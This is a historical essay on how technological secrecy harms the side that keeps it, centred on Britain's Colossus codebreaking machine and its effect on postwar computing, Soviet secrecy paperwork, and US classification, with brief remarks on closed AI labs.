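# What Technological Secrecy Costs the Side That Keeps It: From Colossus to Closed AI Labs

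## How secrecy can harm the side that keeps the secret

Colossus, an electronic machine that British engineers built during the Second World War to break German ciphers, is the standard example of a technology whose secrecy harmed its owner. Britain kept the machine secret for about thirty years and, by a common account, lost an early lead in computing as a result.

Historians, economists and official inquiries have argued that secrecy can harm those who keep it, in cases ranging from Soviet ministries, American weapons laboratories and wartime patents to, more recently, companies that develop AI. A state, firm or laboratory that hides a technology or result from rivals also hides it from people who would have found the mistakes, extended the work or come to join it. It is harder to establish how often this harm occurs and how large it is, partly because the secrecy also conceals the evidence.

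### Classification and compartments

In *Loose Talk*, the historian of science Steven Shapin (2021) defined a secret as knowledge that certain people have and mean certain others not to have. States back that intention with law. In the 1990s the US Congress created the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy, chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan. The commission described an American system based on rules about which information is secret and how to guard it, checks on the people who receive it, and penalties for those who give it away.

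Classification is the legal part of secrecy. It restricts information to cleared people and punishes disclosure. President Obama's executive order *Classified National Security Information* (2009) lets a federal official classify information only if he or she can identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do to national security. Information is labeled Confidential if disclosure would cause damage, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave. A reader needs a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a "need to know", an official finding that this person requires this particular information for a government task. Officials may not classify information to hide an error or to spare an agency embarrassment, and they may not classify basic research that has no clear relation to national security.

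A closed AI lab is a developer that withholds its models' weights and most details of its methods. It protects them with employment contracts, trade-secret law and file access controls, since it has no power to classify information.

Managers compartmentalize a project when they let each person learn only what his or her own task requires. The best-known case is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, forbade workers to discuss their jobs with anyone except designated supervisors, according to the Nuclear Museum. Scientists objected. At Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, the director J. Robert Oppenheimer started a weekly colloquium on technical problems. Groves complained that its speakers ranged too widely over the project, and the two men agreed to admit scientists and keep out technicians. The Department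 of Energy's *Scientists and Security* records that Groves still barred talk of production schedules and of engineering details at the project's other sites, although Los Alamos vitally needed that information.

### What a holder can hide

A holder can hide that a technology exists, what it can do, how it works, or the object itself. In practice, a holder can hide some of these without hiding the others, and the harm to the holder depends on which it hides.

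The most complete form of secrecy is hiding that a technology exists. The White House order lets an agency refuse to confirm or deny that it has certain records when their existence is itself classified. Outsiders who have never heard of a technology cannot criticize it, offer to test it or apply for a job working on it. But a single public use ends this kind of secret, as when the bombing of Hiroshima showed physicists around the world that an atomic bomb would work.

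A holder can admit that a technology exists and still hide what it can do. The 2009 order lists the capabilities and vulnerabilities of systems and scientific or technological matters as separate grounds for classification. According to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026), the Trump administration's executive order of June 2026 directs federal agencies to set up a classified process for assessing how capable AI models are at cyber operations. People may then know a model by name, and even use it, while the government's measurements of it stay secret.

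The American government hid how the bomb worked after it had revealed nearly everything else. The Smyth Report, an official account by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth released on 12 August 1945, described the secret sites and the basic physics of fission and the chain reaction (Nuclear Museum). Its account of the weapon itself was incomplete "for obvious reasons", in the words of TIME's *Atomic Age*. Many scientists doubted that how the bomb worked could stay secret for long. According to the historian Alex Wellerstein (2008), they argued that there was no single "atomic secret", only facts of nature that scientists in any country could discover.

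The Defense Science Board (1970), a panel that advises the Pentagon on research, came to a similar view from experience. Its task force on secrecy, which was led by the physicist Frederick Seitz and included the bomb designer Edward Teller, observed that Britain and China had developed hydrogen weapons without long delay despite elaborate American and Soviet precautions. The task force thought that detailed drawings and manufacturing technique deserved protection, but that research mostly did not.

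The last thing a side can keep secret is the object itself, such as a machine in a locked room or an AI model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model. Whoever has the weights can run the model and modify it. A closed lab may announce a model, publish its test scores and sell access to it over the internet while keeping the weights on its own servers. Outsiders can then test the model as much as the lab allows, but they cannot examine the weights. Such a lab is open to far more criticism than a government that denies having a machine at all, even though both are keeping a secret.

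### Five costs to the holder

Secrecy can leave errors uncaught by preventing outside scrutiny, meaning examination of a technology by competent people whom the holder does not employ or direct. The other harms of secrecy often make these errors worse. Insiders may be just as able as outsiders, but they share assumptions and often a superior. The Defense Science Board warned that officials may have good reason to restrict information about a weapon's weaknesses, since an enemy could exploit them, but may then fail to recognize or repair those weaknesses themselves.

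Secrecy can also prevent follow-on work. Most inventions gain their value from later ones that build on them, by the same inventor or by others. In the Second World War, the US patent office ordered secrecy for more than 11,000 patent applications, and the economist Daniel Gross found in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* that the orders impeded follow-on invention.

Secrecy can also make it harder for people on the side that keeps the secret to work together. The historian Mark Harrison's *Secret Leviathan*, a study of secrecy in the Soviet state, describes how Stalin abruptly tightened the rules in the late 1940s. Officials faced new penalties for sharing secret information with one another, even when their normal work depended on it. They stopped cooperating and focused on protecting themselves, and government business slowed before it recovered.

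Secrecy may drive researchers away or keep them from joining, because they build careers on published work and on the esteem of colleagues who can read it. In 1970 the Defense Science Board noted that laboratories doing highly classified work were finding it increasingly hard to recruit the most brilliant candidates, and one member predicted that American weapons research would be little better than mediocre within a decade. The board attributed part of the decline to isolation and weak accountability to scientific peers.

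Secrecy can also cause knowledge to disappear with the few people who hold it. In recollections published by the Nuclear Museum, Groves said he had put very little in writing during the war because anything on paper "became a security hazard". If there are few written records and only a handful of people know how something works, a few retirements are enough to lose that knowledge. Groves described conditions that could lead to such a loss but did not report one.

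Secrecy also requires spending on guards, safes and clearances, which can be measured. Combining surveys of government and industry, the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy put American spending on protecting classified information at over $5.6 billion for 1995, excluding the CIA. The five costs described above are all intangible. The commission said such costs were difficult, if not impossible, to quantify with any precision, but that any serious evaluation of secrecy had to take them into account.

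Secrecy also harms people other than the holder. Citizens cannot judge decisions they never hear about, and the commission thought that their distrust then spreads to matters where the government has kept no secrets. Rivals and allies spend money finding out what someone else already knows. These harms may be greater than the holder's own, and they may be good reasons to object to secrecy, but they do not show that the holder hurt itself.

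Harm to the holder of a secret is not always easy to separate from harm to others, because a "holder" usually consists of many people with different interests. The commission remarked that officials can increase their power by controlling information, so a secret may benefit the official who keeps it and damage his department. This would explain how harmful secrecy can last for years without anyone having decided that its benefits justified the harm. In the wartime patent case, the government ordered the secrecy, and Gross wrote in a summary for VoxEU that the inventors bore the costs and constraints. Their losses count as harm to the holder only if the holder is the country as a whole.

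### When a loss counts

Secrecy harmed the holder only if the holder lost something it would have had if it had disclosed the secret and all else had stayed the same (the counterfactual). Secrecy must also have caused the loss, rather than lack of money, a stronger rival or bad management. An account of somebody keeping a secret and later falling behind therefore proves little by itself.

The Defense Science Board's examples show how hard the conditions are to meet. The board held that the American lead in microwave electronics and computers rose greatly after a decision in 1946 to release the results of wartime research. That may well be true, but in those same years the armed services were paying for electronics research, wartime engineers were moving into industry and commercial buyers were appearing. The board made no comparison that would separate the effect of the release from these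 other causes, and its task force wrote only that declassification had "probably" helped. The example of trouble with recruiting has a similar weakness. In 1970 American campuses were in revolt against the Vietnam War, and a young physicist who turned down a weapons laboratory may have objected to the weapons more than the secrecy.

"Disclosure" also needs a definition, because a holder has options between silence and full publication. It can release results after a delay, publish the science but keep the production drawings secret, or show everything to a few outsiders who sign an agreement. If ten independent experts with full access would have caught an error, the holder could have avoided the loss and still kept the secret from everyone else. Such a case is evidence against restricting access to too few people, but much weaker evidence against secrecy from the public or rivals. Limited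 disclosure is less likely to prevent the loss of follow-on work, because the people who would have done that work are often ones the holder would never have thought to invite.

Secrecy also benefits those who keep it. The Moynihan commission cited the codebreaking programmes that the Allies hid from Germany and Japan, and the reconnaissance aircraft that Lockheed developed in secret from the 1950s to watch the Soviet Union. Secrecy gave the Allies the advantage of surprise, and it protected a lead in reconnaissance aircraft. Some secrets also guard against misuse. The White House order sets time limits on classification but exempts the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction from the ordinary limits.

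According to the Defense Science Board, a lead won through secrecy is temporary unless each advance is followed by another. Its task force guessed that tightly controlled information stays secret for perhaps five years on average, and advised against counting on more than one year for anything vital. Even at Los Alamos, a fenced site, two scientists passed details of the bomb's design to Soviet intelligence. According to the Department of Energy's history, neither Klaus Fuchs nor Theodore Hall knew the other was spying.

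Gross found that wartime secrecy orders impeded later invention and restricted commercial use, but also seem to have kept sensitive technology out of public view. His evidence establishes a cost, but whether the United States was worse off on balance depends on what Germany and Japan would have done with the inventions, which patent records don't show. Moynihan went further in a later book, writing that secrecy in the name of national security "has put that very security in harm's way", a passage quoted in Issues in Science and Technology's *The Perils of Keeping Secrets*. This claim of net harm needs much more evidence than a list of costs.

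Few holders of secrets choose between total secrecy and none, so the useful question is often how much to keep secret. Harrison describes how secrecy helped the Bolsheviks hold power and build up their state, but beyond a certain point more secrecy made the regime safer and the state less capable. The Defense Science Board thought the United States was well past such a point in 1970. It suggested that officials could cut the volume of classified technical information by as much as 90 percent, and it expected the remainder to be better protected because officials could then enforce the rules properly. Some members favored complete openness, but the board as a whole judged this impractical, given how Americans then felt about defense secrets.

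Four kinds of evidence bear on these questions, and they differ in what they can establish. A case history can trace one secret step by step to one loss, but writers tend to pick cases that ended badly and can seldom observe what would have happened without the secrecy. Archives record what officials did and complained about at the time, including harms they hid from the public, but they also lack evidence of the alternative. A natural experiment, in which an event outside the researchers' control exposes some cases to a change and not others, comes closest to showing the alternative and can measure the loss, at least for the cases it covers. Arguments, such as the one that an AI developer would harm itself by hiding how much its own systems speed up its research, can show which harms to expect and under what assumptions, but not how large they are.

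## Colossus and the claim that secrecy lost Britain its computing lead

Britain certainly hid Colossus, but whether this lost the country its lead in computing is much harder to establish. The answer depends on what the machines could do and on what the people who knew about them did after 1945.

### What Colossus counted

Germany sent its highest-level military messages by teleprinter, a machine that turns typed text into electrical pulses. Where no cable ran, the messages went by radio, and an attachment built by the Lorenz company encrypted each one as the operator typed it. British codebreakers at Bletchley Park, an estate north-west of London, called this cipher Tunny. *Contextualizing Colossus* (Haigh and Priestley, 2020) uses wartime letters and memoranda to reconstruct how the British came to attack it by machine.

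A teleprinter represents each character as five binary digits. The Lorenz attachment produced a stream of characters, the key, and added one key character to each message character, giving 0 where two digits matched and 1 where they differed. Adding the same key again restores the message, so the receiving operator only had to set his attachment the same way. Twelve wheels, each ringed with small pins, generated the key. Five of them, which the British called the chi wheels, turned one step with every character. Two others controlled whether the remaining five, the psi wheels, all turned or all stood still.

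To read a message, the codebreakers needed the pattern of pins on the wheels and the position from which each wheel had started. The chi wheels alone had about 22 million possible combinations of starting positions. Late in 1942 the mathematician Bill Tutte found a way to test two wheels at a time. He looked at changes, meaning whether each digit in a stream differed from the one before it. Write Δ for a stream of changes, c1 and c2 for the first two of the five digit streams in the intercepted message, p1 and p2 for the same two streams in the original German, and χ and ψ for the output of the chi and psi wheels. Then

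Δ(c1 + c2) = Δ(p1 + p2) + Δ(χ1 + χ2) + Δ(ψ1 + ψ2).

The psi wheels often stood still, and German operators often repeated characters, so the terms for the German text and for the psi wheels were 0 more often than 1. So at the correct starting position, the changes in the intercepted message agreed with the changes in the chi wheels somewhat more than half the time, whereas at a wrong position they agreed about half the time by chance.

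The first two chi wheels have 41 and 31 positions, which makes 1,271 combinations, and for each one somebody had to count the agreements along the whole message. The correct combination gave only slightly more agreements than chance. Suppose the streams agreed 55 percent of the time at that combination. A message of 2,000 characters would then give about 1,100 agreements, against 1,000 expected by chance with a standard deviation of about 22, and a surplus of 100 stands out even among 1,271 counts. In a message of 200 characters, the surplus would be 10 and the standard deviation 7, so the correct combination would be hard to tell from the wrong ones. The method needed long messages and a great deal of accurate counting, which is why the codebreakers wanted a machine.

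The first machine they got, in June 1943, read two loops of paper tape, one carrying the message and the other the wheel patterns. They named it Heath Robinson, after a cartoonist who drew absurd contraptions. It worked, but the two fast-moving tapes were hard to keep in step. Tommy Flowers, who led the switching group at the Post Office research station at Dollis Hill in London, had proposed the machine that became Colossus, which generated the wheel patterns electronically so that only the message needed a tape.

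The first Colossus reached Bletchley Park in January 1944. It had about 1,600 valves (vacuum tubes) and read 5,000 characters a second, so it could try all 1,271 positions on a message of 5,000 characters in about 21 minutes. Later models, with about 2,400 valves, tested five positions in each pass of the tape and needed a little over four minutes. By March 1944 the first machine was handling around 15 messages a day, compared with one a day for each working Robinson.

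### How close it came to being a computer

Colossus found the starting positions of some of the wheels. People then worked out the rest by hand and decrypted the message on a separate machine. The computer scientist Brian Randell interviewed the people who had built and used Colossus, and in *The COLOSSUS* (1980) he classed it as a special-purpose electronic computer. Operators controlled it with switches and plugboards, and it could choose its next step according to whether a count had passed a certain value.

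Colossus had no stored program and almost no memory to hold one. Jack Good, one of the codebreakers, recalled that a colleague had shown how to plug up the machine to multiply two numbers, but that this took too much plugging to be worth doing. Donald Michie, another codebreaker, thought that any use unconnected with its original purpose would have been "strained and artificial".

The natural comparison is with ENIAC, the electronic calculator that the University of Pennsylvania's Moore School built for the US Army and first used in late 1945 or early 1946. ENIAC had about 18,000 valves, did ordinary arithmetic and could hold twenty ten-digit numbers. Randell judged that both machines were specialized, ENIAC for numerical work and Colossus, somewhat more narrowly, for one kind of logical operation on binary digits. Colossus ran nearly two years earlier, but the ENIAC group went on to design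 EDVAC, a practical machine with its program in memory, and that design led to the modern computer.

### What Britain destroyed and when it told

Bletchley Park had ten Colossus machines by the end of the war, and the last work on old Tunny messages finished on 8 July 1945. Edward Travis, the head of Bletchley Park, kept two of the machines on the advice of Max Newman, the Cambridge mathematician whose section used them. Those two went to Bletchley Park's successor, Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), and staff dismantled the other eight. Flowers later said he burned the drawings at Dollis Hill on orders.

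Some of the parts were reused. *Was the Manchester Baby conceived at Bletchley Park?* (Anderson, 2007) describes an escorted lorry that carried seven to nine tons of components to Manchester University in December 1945. Newman, who had just become a professor there, had endorsed a request for the material of two complete machines. Everything was to be unrecognisable except the racks of counters and the frames that held the tapes. GCHQ tried over the years to adapt its own two machines to more general work, with mixed success, and probably used the last one until about 1961.

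The government kept information about Colossus secret for longer than it kept the machines. Randell asked it to declassify Colossus in 1972. It declined, though the Prime Minister's Office assured him that somebody would write a classified official history. On 20 October 1975 the government released photographs with a caption that confirmed the machine's existence, described some of its features and named Newman and Flowers. It still withheld the detailed design and how Bletchley Park had used the machines. The *General Report on Tunny*, a long technical account that codebreakers wrote in 1945, became public only in 2000. Britain therefore hid the existence of Colossus for about thirty years and its full working method for about fifty-five.

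### The lost decade

The philosopher Jack Copeland, who has written several books about Alan Turing and about Colossus, has made the boldest claim about what Britain lost through secrecy. In *Turing: Pioneer of the Information Age* (2013), in a passage that Haigh and Priestley quote, he described Britain smashing the most sophisticated electronic machines in Europe. He argued that if eight of them had been public from mid-1945, Turing, Newman and Flowers would quickly have adapted them to scientific work, and the internet and the personal computer might have arrived "a decade or more earlier".

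The claim assumes that the machines could have been adapted and that adapting them would have moved the whole field forward by years. Haigh and Priestley dispute that they could have been adapted. Newman, who knew better than anyone what Colossus could do, told Travis on 3 June 1945 that there would be "no further use for Colossi" once the Tunny work ended, apart from a few specimens for further investigation. He wanted to save the tape readers and the counters for the computing groups that the National Physical Laboratory and others were planning. He thought the counters were nearly worthless as scrap but very valuable intact. He thought the racks that imitated the Lorenz wheels, which held most of the valves in the first Colossus, were good only for breaking up.

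The Americans came to a similar view. At the end of the war Britain offered them a Colossus, but they declined it and were keen to have a Robinson instead. The Robinson was older and slower, but it could compare any two streams of digits punched on tape, while the electronics of Colossus could only imitate the wheels of one German cipher machine.

Newman, however, was clearing out a codebreaking section, and nobody was asking him what physicists or engineers might do with a free Colossus. Randell found that the machine had proved more flexible than its designers expected and that codebreakers had used it for several unplanned jobs. After the war, GCHQ kept two machines and people who understood them, and secrecy didn't prevent its staff from experimenting. In more than a decade they managed some adaptations, far short of the general scientific computer that Copeland imagined, although GCHQ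 was presumably interested in codebreaking and not in physics.

Newman's plans for a computer at Manchester, which did not include developing Colossus, are perhaps the most telling evidence. He later reported to the Royal Society that he had originally meant to copy one of the types already under construction in 1946, to have a working machine as soon as possible.

Another problem with the idea that disclosure would have moved the field forward by a decade is that the US Army showed a comparable machine, ENIAC, to the press in February 1946. If Britain had announced Colossus in the summer of 1945, the world would have learned perhaps eight months sooner that a machine with thousands of valves could run reliably. But the lack of a large, fast memory, rather than reliability, held up the first modern computers, and Colossus did not solve the memory problem. The Manchester engineers spent most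 of 1947 getting a cathode ray tube to store 2,048 binary digits, and only then turned in earnest to the rest of the computer.

Haigh and Priestley therefore make a much stronger case than Copeland about the machines. Their evidence has less bearing on what the people who built and used the machines had learned, and a more modest version of Copeland's claim could be based on that knowledge.

### What travelled in people's heads

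Newman took the most with him from Bletchley Park. According to Anderson, he began planning a computer almost as soon as he saw Colossus run, and he left Cambridge for Manchester largely because he could build one there. The physicist Patrick Blackett, who had recommended him to Bletchley in 1942, was already at Manchester and pressed him to come. Jack Good and David Rees, both from Newman's wartime section, went with him.

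Secrecy got in the way less than one might expect, because the people in charge made exceptions. Willis Jackson, Manchester's professor of electrical engineering, visited Bletchley Park in the summer of 1945 to choose components. Good recalled that Douglas Hartree, the leading British authority on calculating machines, also saw the Colossi soon after the war, on an invitation meant to win his support for Newman's project. In July 1946 the Royal Society awarded Newman £20,000 for capital costs and £3,000 a year for five years. His application had proposed a division of labour borrowed from the war. A small group of mathematicians would explain the problem to an engineer, who would spend some weeks learning at Dollis Hill before the staff there drew up the detailed design.

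Manchester appointed Frederic Williams, a radar engineer with an international reputation, to Jackson's chair. Williams and his assistant Tom Kilburn built the cathode ray tube memory and then a small computer that used it. On 21 June 1948 this machine, later known as the Manchester Baby, became the first electronic computer to run a program from its own memory.

Historians disagree about how much the Baby owed to Newman's group. Simon Lavington, an engineer who had worked with Kilburn, wrote that the mathematicians took no active role in designing Manchester's computers. Anderson calls the idea of two separate projects a myth. He cites a block diagram of a computer that Good drew on 3 June 1947 and Newman passed to Kilburn a week later. Williams recalled that he and Kilburn had known nothing about computers until Newman explained them, which took "all of half an hour". Kilburn, when asked,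 said he had no idea where he had learned what a computer was.

Anderson's evidence does show collaboration, but it shows a smaller debt to Colossus. In that half hour, Newman explained how a machine keeps numbers and instructions at addresses in its memory, an idea that came from Turing's work and from the EDVAC plans. Newman had sent Rees to the Moore School to hear those plans in the summer of 1946, and he visited himself later that year. Newman took from Colossus his conviction that a large electronic machine would work, his experience of running such a project, and several tons of parts, at least some of which ended up in the Baby.

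Turing knew about Colossus but had little to do with it. At Newman's suggestion he joined the National Physical Laboratory, the government's centre for measurement and standards, where he wrote one of the first complete designs for a stored-program computer, the Automatic Computing Engine, or ACE. When the laboratory's executive committee considered the design in March 1946, the covering memorandum did not mention Turing's wartime work, though it did say that Sir Edward Travis of the Foreign Office would support it. Few committee members can have known why Travis's opinion mattered, but he could vouch for the project without revealing anything secret.

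For a while the laboratory planned to have Allen Coombs and William Chandler, two of the engineers who had worked on Colossus, build ACE at Dollis Hill. The plan fell through, and Turing grew tired of the delays and left for Manchester in 1948. Coombs and Chandler meanwhile needed a machine to analyze recordings from radar that tracked aircraft for the Ministry of Supply, so they built MOSAIC, a general-purpose computer based on an early version of Turing's design.

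Randell thought these links explained how a country ravaged by war could start so many good computer projects immediately afterwards, a question that had puzzled Herman Goldstine, an American mathematician in the ENIAC group. Randell considered Colossus an important and unappreciated source of that vitality. Flowers similarly told him that when stored-program computers became known, the engineers were able "to go right ahead with their development".

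Randell warned readers that his witnesses were describing their own work thirty years later without access to their files. Parts of his account have since been corrected from the archives, including when work on Colossus began and whether Bletchley Park opposed it. But it is well documented that Newman, Turing, Good, Rees, Coombs and Chandler all worked on computers within a few years of the war, despite the secrecy about Colossus.

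### What stayed with Flowers

Flowers is the exception, and much of the sense of waste in the Colossus story comes from what happened to him. In September 1945 he and Chandler went to the United States for about six weeks to learn about data recording and American calculating machines. They visited Bell Laboratories, Harvard, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Moore School, where they met John von Neumann and ENIAC's designers, Presper Eckert and John Mauchly, and heard about the plans for EDVAC. They could not mention Colossus and had to be discreet about how much they knew. Flowers noticed that ENIAC used a British counting circuit that he had found too temperamental and had redesigned for Colossus. Goldstine later listed the early British visitors by name, but wrote only that these two came from the Post Office research station.

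The silence kept a good deal of useful knowledge from the Americans. Flowers had learned that valves rarely failed if left switched on, and had used a single clock pulse to synchronise a large machine. The visit was almost entirely a gain for Britain, since its engineers could learn from the Americans without disclosing anything. Any loss was indirect, in that Flowers could not build a reputation among the people who were about to lead the field or learn from them how to improve his methods. The secrecy was also incomplete, because Flowers held a British patent, dated November 1944, on his redesigned counting circuit.

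Soon after Flowers returned, Gordon Radley, the director of Dollis Hill, moved him back to telephones. Secrecy had not hidden Flowers's ability from Radley, who had supervised the work for Bletchley Park from the start. He knew exactly what Flowers could do and wanted him on the telephone network. Flowers had begun planning for that work in 1944, when he handed Colossus over to Coombs. By about 1950 his group had finished the basic design of an all-electronic telephone exchange, an ambition he had held since before he went to Bletchley Park. Without secrecy, a minister or a manufacturer might have heard about Colossus and asked for him, but there is no sign that anyone who did know about it tried.

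According to a popular story, the Bank of England refused Flowers a loan to build another machine like Colossus because it did not believe such a machine could work, and his oath of secrecy kept him from replying that he had already built several. The story appears in recent biographical sketches, but not in Randell's account, which draws on two interviews with Flowers and nine of his letters, or in the archival study by Haigh and Priestley.

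That does not refute the loan story, since Randell was asking about the machine and Flowers was still under restrictions in 1975. But there are other reasons to doubt it. A central bank is an odd place for a salaried Post Office engineer to seek a business loan. After February 1946, Flowers could have pointed to ENIAC as proof that such machines worked. The story is also often told with the claim that he paid for much of Colossus himself, which is hard to reconcile with the letters of 1943. General Hastings Ismay, Churchill's chief military adviser, authorized "every facility in the way of staff and materials" for the work on Tunny, and officials at Bletchley Park invoked Churchill's name to obtain components. Until somebody produces a letter or a bank record, the loan cannot count as evidence that secrecy held back British computing.

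The members of the Women's Royal Naval Service who operated Colossus also left with knowledge that went largely unused. They learned to change the tapes quickly and to run batches of short jobs in a few seconds each, and some followed written decision procedures without a mathematician present. A senior operator managed several machines and scheduled the jobs for each. Randell reported that it was a long time before those involved again saw a room that worked so much like a modern computer installation. Employers in the 1950s had to learn how to staff and organize such rooms, while secrecy prevented the people who had already done it from saying so.

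### American codebreakers in the computer business

The United States also had secret codebreaking machines, and their builders had to keep quiet too. Comparing what happened to the builders in each country is useful because both groups left the war with similar secret experience of fast electronic counting.

After the war, three American naval codebreakers, John Howard, Howard Engstrom and Charles Tompkins, helped found a company called Engineering Research Associates. John Howard had led the group that built a photoelectric comparison machine designed by the engineer Vannevar Bush and similar in concept to Heath Robinson. According to Randell, the company built an electronic computer called ATLAS, with magnetic drum memory, under a contract with the US Navy, which took delivery in 1950. The company then produced a commercial version, the ERA 1101.

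The American government kept its codebreaking machines secret but let a private company sell a computer developed from them, whereas the British government took some of its wartime engineers into intelligence work. Haigh and Priestley describe how British intelligence recruited staff from the Post Office and from the British Tabulating Machine Company, the office-machine firm that had made the bombe, Bletchley Park's other major codebreaking machine. These engineers built it four new Robinsons with Colossus-type circuits. After finishing MOSAIC, Chandler returned to the Foreign Office and stayed until 1968.

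If that difference mattered, the fault lay with how Britain organized the work, not with the secrecy of Colossus, since the Americans kept their secrets too. The keeper of a secret can conceal what a machine was for and still let its builders sell the general technique. But one company's history can't show that the American arrangement was decisive, and Britain also had a commercial outlet. Ferranti, an electrical firm, turned the Manchester design into a product, and the university had a new building for its Ferranti Mark 1 in 1951. Gordon Welchman, who had overseen much of Bletchley Park's attack on Enigma, Germany's other main cipher, moved to the United States, taught the first course on digital computers in MIT's electrical engineering department, and later worked for Engineering Research Associates.

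### Other explanations of the decline

The timing of Britain's decline in computing is hard to reconcile with the claim that secrecy caused it. If secrecy about Colossus had crippled British computing, the damage should have shown in the late 1940s, when the knowledge was new and few people had it. But Britain ran the first stored-program computer in 1948 and was selling computers a few years later. It fell behind mostly in the 1950s and 1960s, when the principles of computing were already in textbooks.

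Historians of that later period have explanations that don't involve Colossus. Mar Hicks, in *Programmed Inequality* (2017), blames Britain's treatment of the women who ran its computers. The civil service had classed machine operation as women's work, with low pay and little chance of promotion. In the 1960s, when officials came to see computers as instruments of control, they tried to give the work to young men of management rank, many of whom lacked the skills or did not want the job. In Hicks's account, the resulting labour shortage pushed the government towards very large central computers that a small staff could run, and the government encouraged British manufacturers to merge into a single company, ICL, to supply them, while the market was moving towards smaller machines.

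Martin Campbell-Kelly's business history *ICL* (1989) begins much earlier, with punched cards. One of ICL's ancestors, the British Tabulating Machine Company, had for decades sold equipment throughout the British Empire under a licence from the company that became IBM. The arrangement ended in 1949, so just as office machinery began to turn electronic, the British firm had to compete with the much larger company whose designs it had depended on.

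These are case histories too, and we can't test what would have happened in the 1960s with better personnel policy or without IBM. But they explain the decline through publicly visible decisions about staffing, mergers and products, made while it was happening. Secrecy probably added only a little to the process Hicks describes. The Colossus operators were early, expert computer staff who could not tell employers about their experience, but Hicks argues that British employers undervalued experienced women even when they knew about it.

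### The losses that remain

If Britain had announced Colossus in the summer of 1945 and everything else had stayed the same, Newman would still have gone to Manchester, Williams would still have had to invent a memory, and Radley would still have had a telephone network to repair. Engineers elsewhere would have read about Flowers's clocked circuits and his way of keeping valves working some months before they read about ENIAC. Flowers might have received offers, and a British firm might have backed him. It is reasonable to count this as a loss, possibly a serious one for a country with few electronic engineers of his ability, but nobody has evidence that secrecy prevented an actual offer.

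Secrecy clearly denied people credit for their work. Flowers received £1,000 from the government's scheme for inventors. Coombs and his colleague Sidney Broadhurst received £100 each, and Chandler, who was on a lower grade, received nothing. Randell found no mention of Colossus in the testimony or documents from the long American lawsuit over the ENIAC patents. Tutte did better than most, since Trinity College, Cambridge, elected him to a fellowship in 1942, though he believed that only one or two of the electors could have known why. These losses fell mainly on individuals, but Britain also lost some prestige, and for decades historians left Colossus, one of the main early machines, out of the history of computing.

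Earlier disclosure would have had drawbacks too. In 1945 GCHQ still expected to use the Robinsons on new problems, and it kept using an adapted Colossus until about 1961. British codebreakers had most reason to keep quiet in the same years that other engineers could have learned most from Flowers. By the 1960s the government could probably have revealed Colossus at much less risk, but the machine's electronics were obsolete by then, so disclosure could only have corrected the record. The delay from then until 1975 is the hardest part of the secrecy to defend, and it mostly harmed engineers waiting for recognition.

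Secrecy also did smaller harm during the war itself, which is easier to trace. Before he worked for Bletchley Park, Flowers helped with a device that aimed anti-aircraft guns by sound. He had a clearance for radar and knew it would make the device obsolete before anyone finished it, but he was not allowed to tell his colleagues, who kept working on it. In the summer of 1943 Welchman, then still in charge of the Enigma machines, was complaining about Flowers's "reckless use of valves" and wanted his influence "completely removed". By November, after a new job had given him a wider view, Welchman was asking his contacts for components to finish Colossus. Haigh and Priestley suspect that secrecy between sections had until then kept him from knowing that Flowers was doing vital work in another part of Bletchley Park.

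## Soviet secrecy in the archives: paperwork, compartments and hidden faults

Britain hid a handful of machines inside a fairly open society, whereas the Soviet Union hid most of what its government did. Between 1930 and 1941, the central government and its main economic committee issued 32,415 decrees and published 3,990 of them, according to a count by the economic historian R. W. Davies that Harrison quotes. After the Soviet state collapsed in 1991, historians could read many of the hidden files, which give good evidence of how much time and paper officials used to keep secrets. Whether secrecy also delayed work on bombs, rockets or reactors differs from one programme to the next.

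### The secrecy tax

Every Soviet enterprise, office and institute had a secret department, which party members staffed and the political police supervised. All classified paper passed through it. Harrison (2013), in *Accounting for Secrets*, traced a classified document from typing to burning. The typist noted on the back how many copies existed and where each had gone. The sender and recipient each recorded it in their own ledger. In important offices the staff counted all their secret papers on the first of every month. An official who took over a department signed for everything in it. When papers were no longer needed, at least two officers certified that they had burned them.

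People could spend years investigating one missing page. In 1944 Stalin's war cabinet telegraphed a secret instruction to a factory manager. The manager was away, so the town's party secretary took it for safe keeping. Five years later somebody asked where it was. The inquiry took two more years, went up to Stalin's chief of staff and found nobody guilty.

Harrison compares these procedures to a turnover tax, which a government levies each time goods change hands. The "secrecy tax" took up officials' working time whenever a classified paper moved, so a decree sent to every establishment of a ministry could incur it hundreds of times. Unlike a real tax, it raised no revenue. The ledgers and inventories were also secret, so they had to be listed in later inventories. If every ten pages of secret paper required one page of records, that page would require another tenth of a page, and so on,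 for a total of about 1.11 pages. The real ratio of records to documents was sometimes far higher. The new head of a KGB (political police) department in Soviet Lithuania signed for 1,400 pages of documents in files and 2,600 pages of ledgers listing correspondence when taking over in June 1965.

To estimate the tax, Harrison used the catalogue of the Lithuanian KGB's papers, which the Hoover Institution in California holds on microfilm. The digital catalogue describes each file, so he could sort the files by keyword. He set aside 1,880 operational case files, which held many personal records from outside the KGB, and sorted 3,433 management files of plans, reports and instructions. Of the 1,003 management files from 1954 to 1982, when Lithuania was at peace, 34 percent concerned the tracking of secret papers, 20 percent ordinary police work and 10 percent matters relating to foreigners.

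He thinks the true share may have been higher, because the KGB seems to have burned most of its correspondence ledgers after a few years. In the files from 1983 onward, the share jumps to 71 percent, largely because 249 ledgers from 1984 and 1985 survived. The figure therefore depends on which papers were kept, and a change in what was burned could move it a long way.

The Lithuanian figure of a third of files is high compared with the other figures Harrison could find. Paperwork took about 5 percent of the London police budget in the mid-2000s, and in 2010 American spending on protecting classified information came to 3.1 percent of the labour costs of defence, diplomacy and justice. Those are shares of money rather than files, so the gap, about tenfold in the American case, is only a rough guide. Harrison says neither comparison is completely satisfactory.

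### What the figure leaves out

The KGB office in Lithuania had about 1,200 staff and no laboratories. Applying its figure to a design bureau means assuming that the bureau handled secret papers in the same proportion as the political police, that tracking a secret took as much work per file as other business did, and that the archive kept a fair sample of both. Harrison lists these assumptions, finds some of them flimsy, and suggests a third only for the core agencies of Soviet government in normal times. A bureau that designed rocket engines would also have produced drawings and test results, which would lower the share. But it would have exchanged papers with dozens of suppliers too, and each exchange would have added secrecy paperwork.

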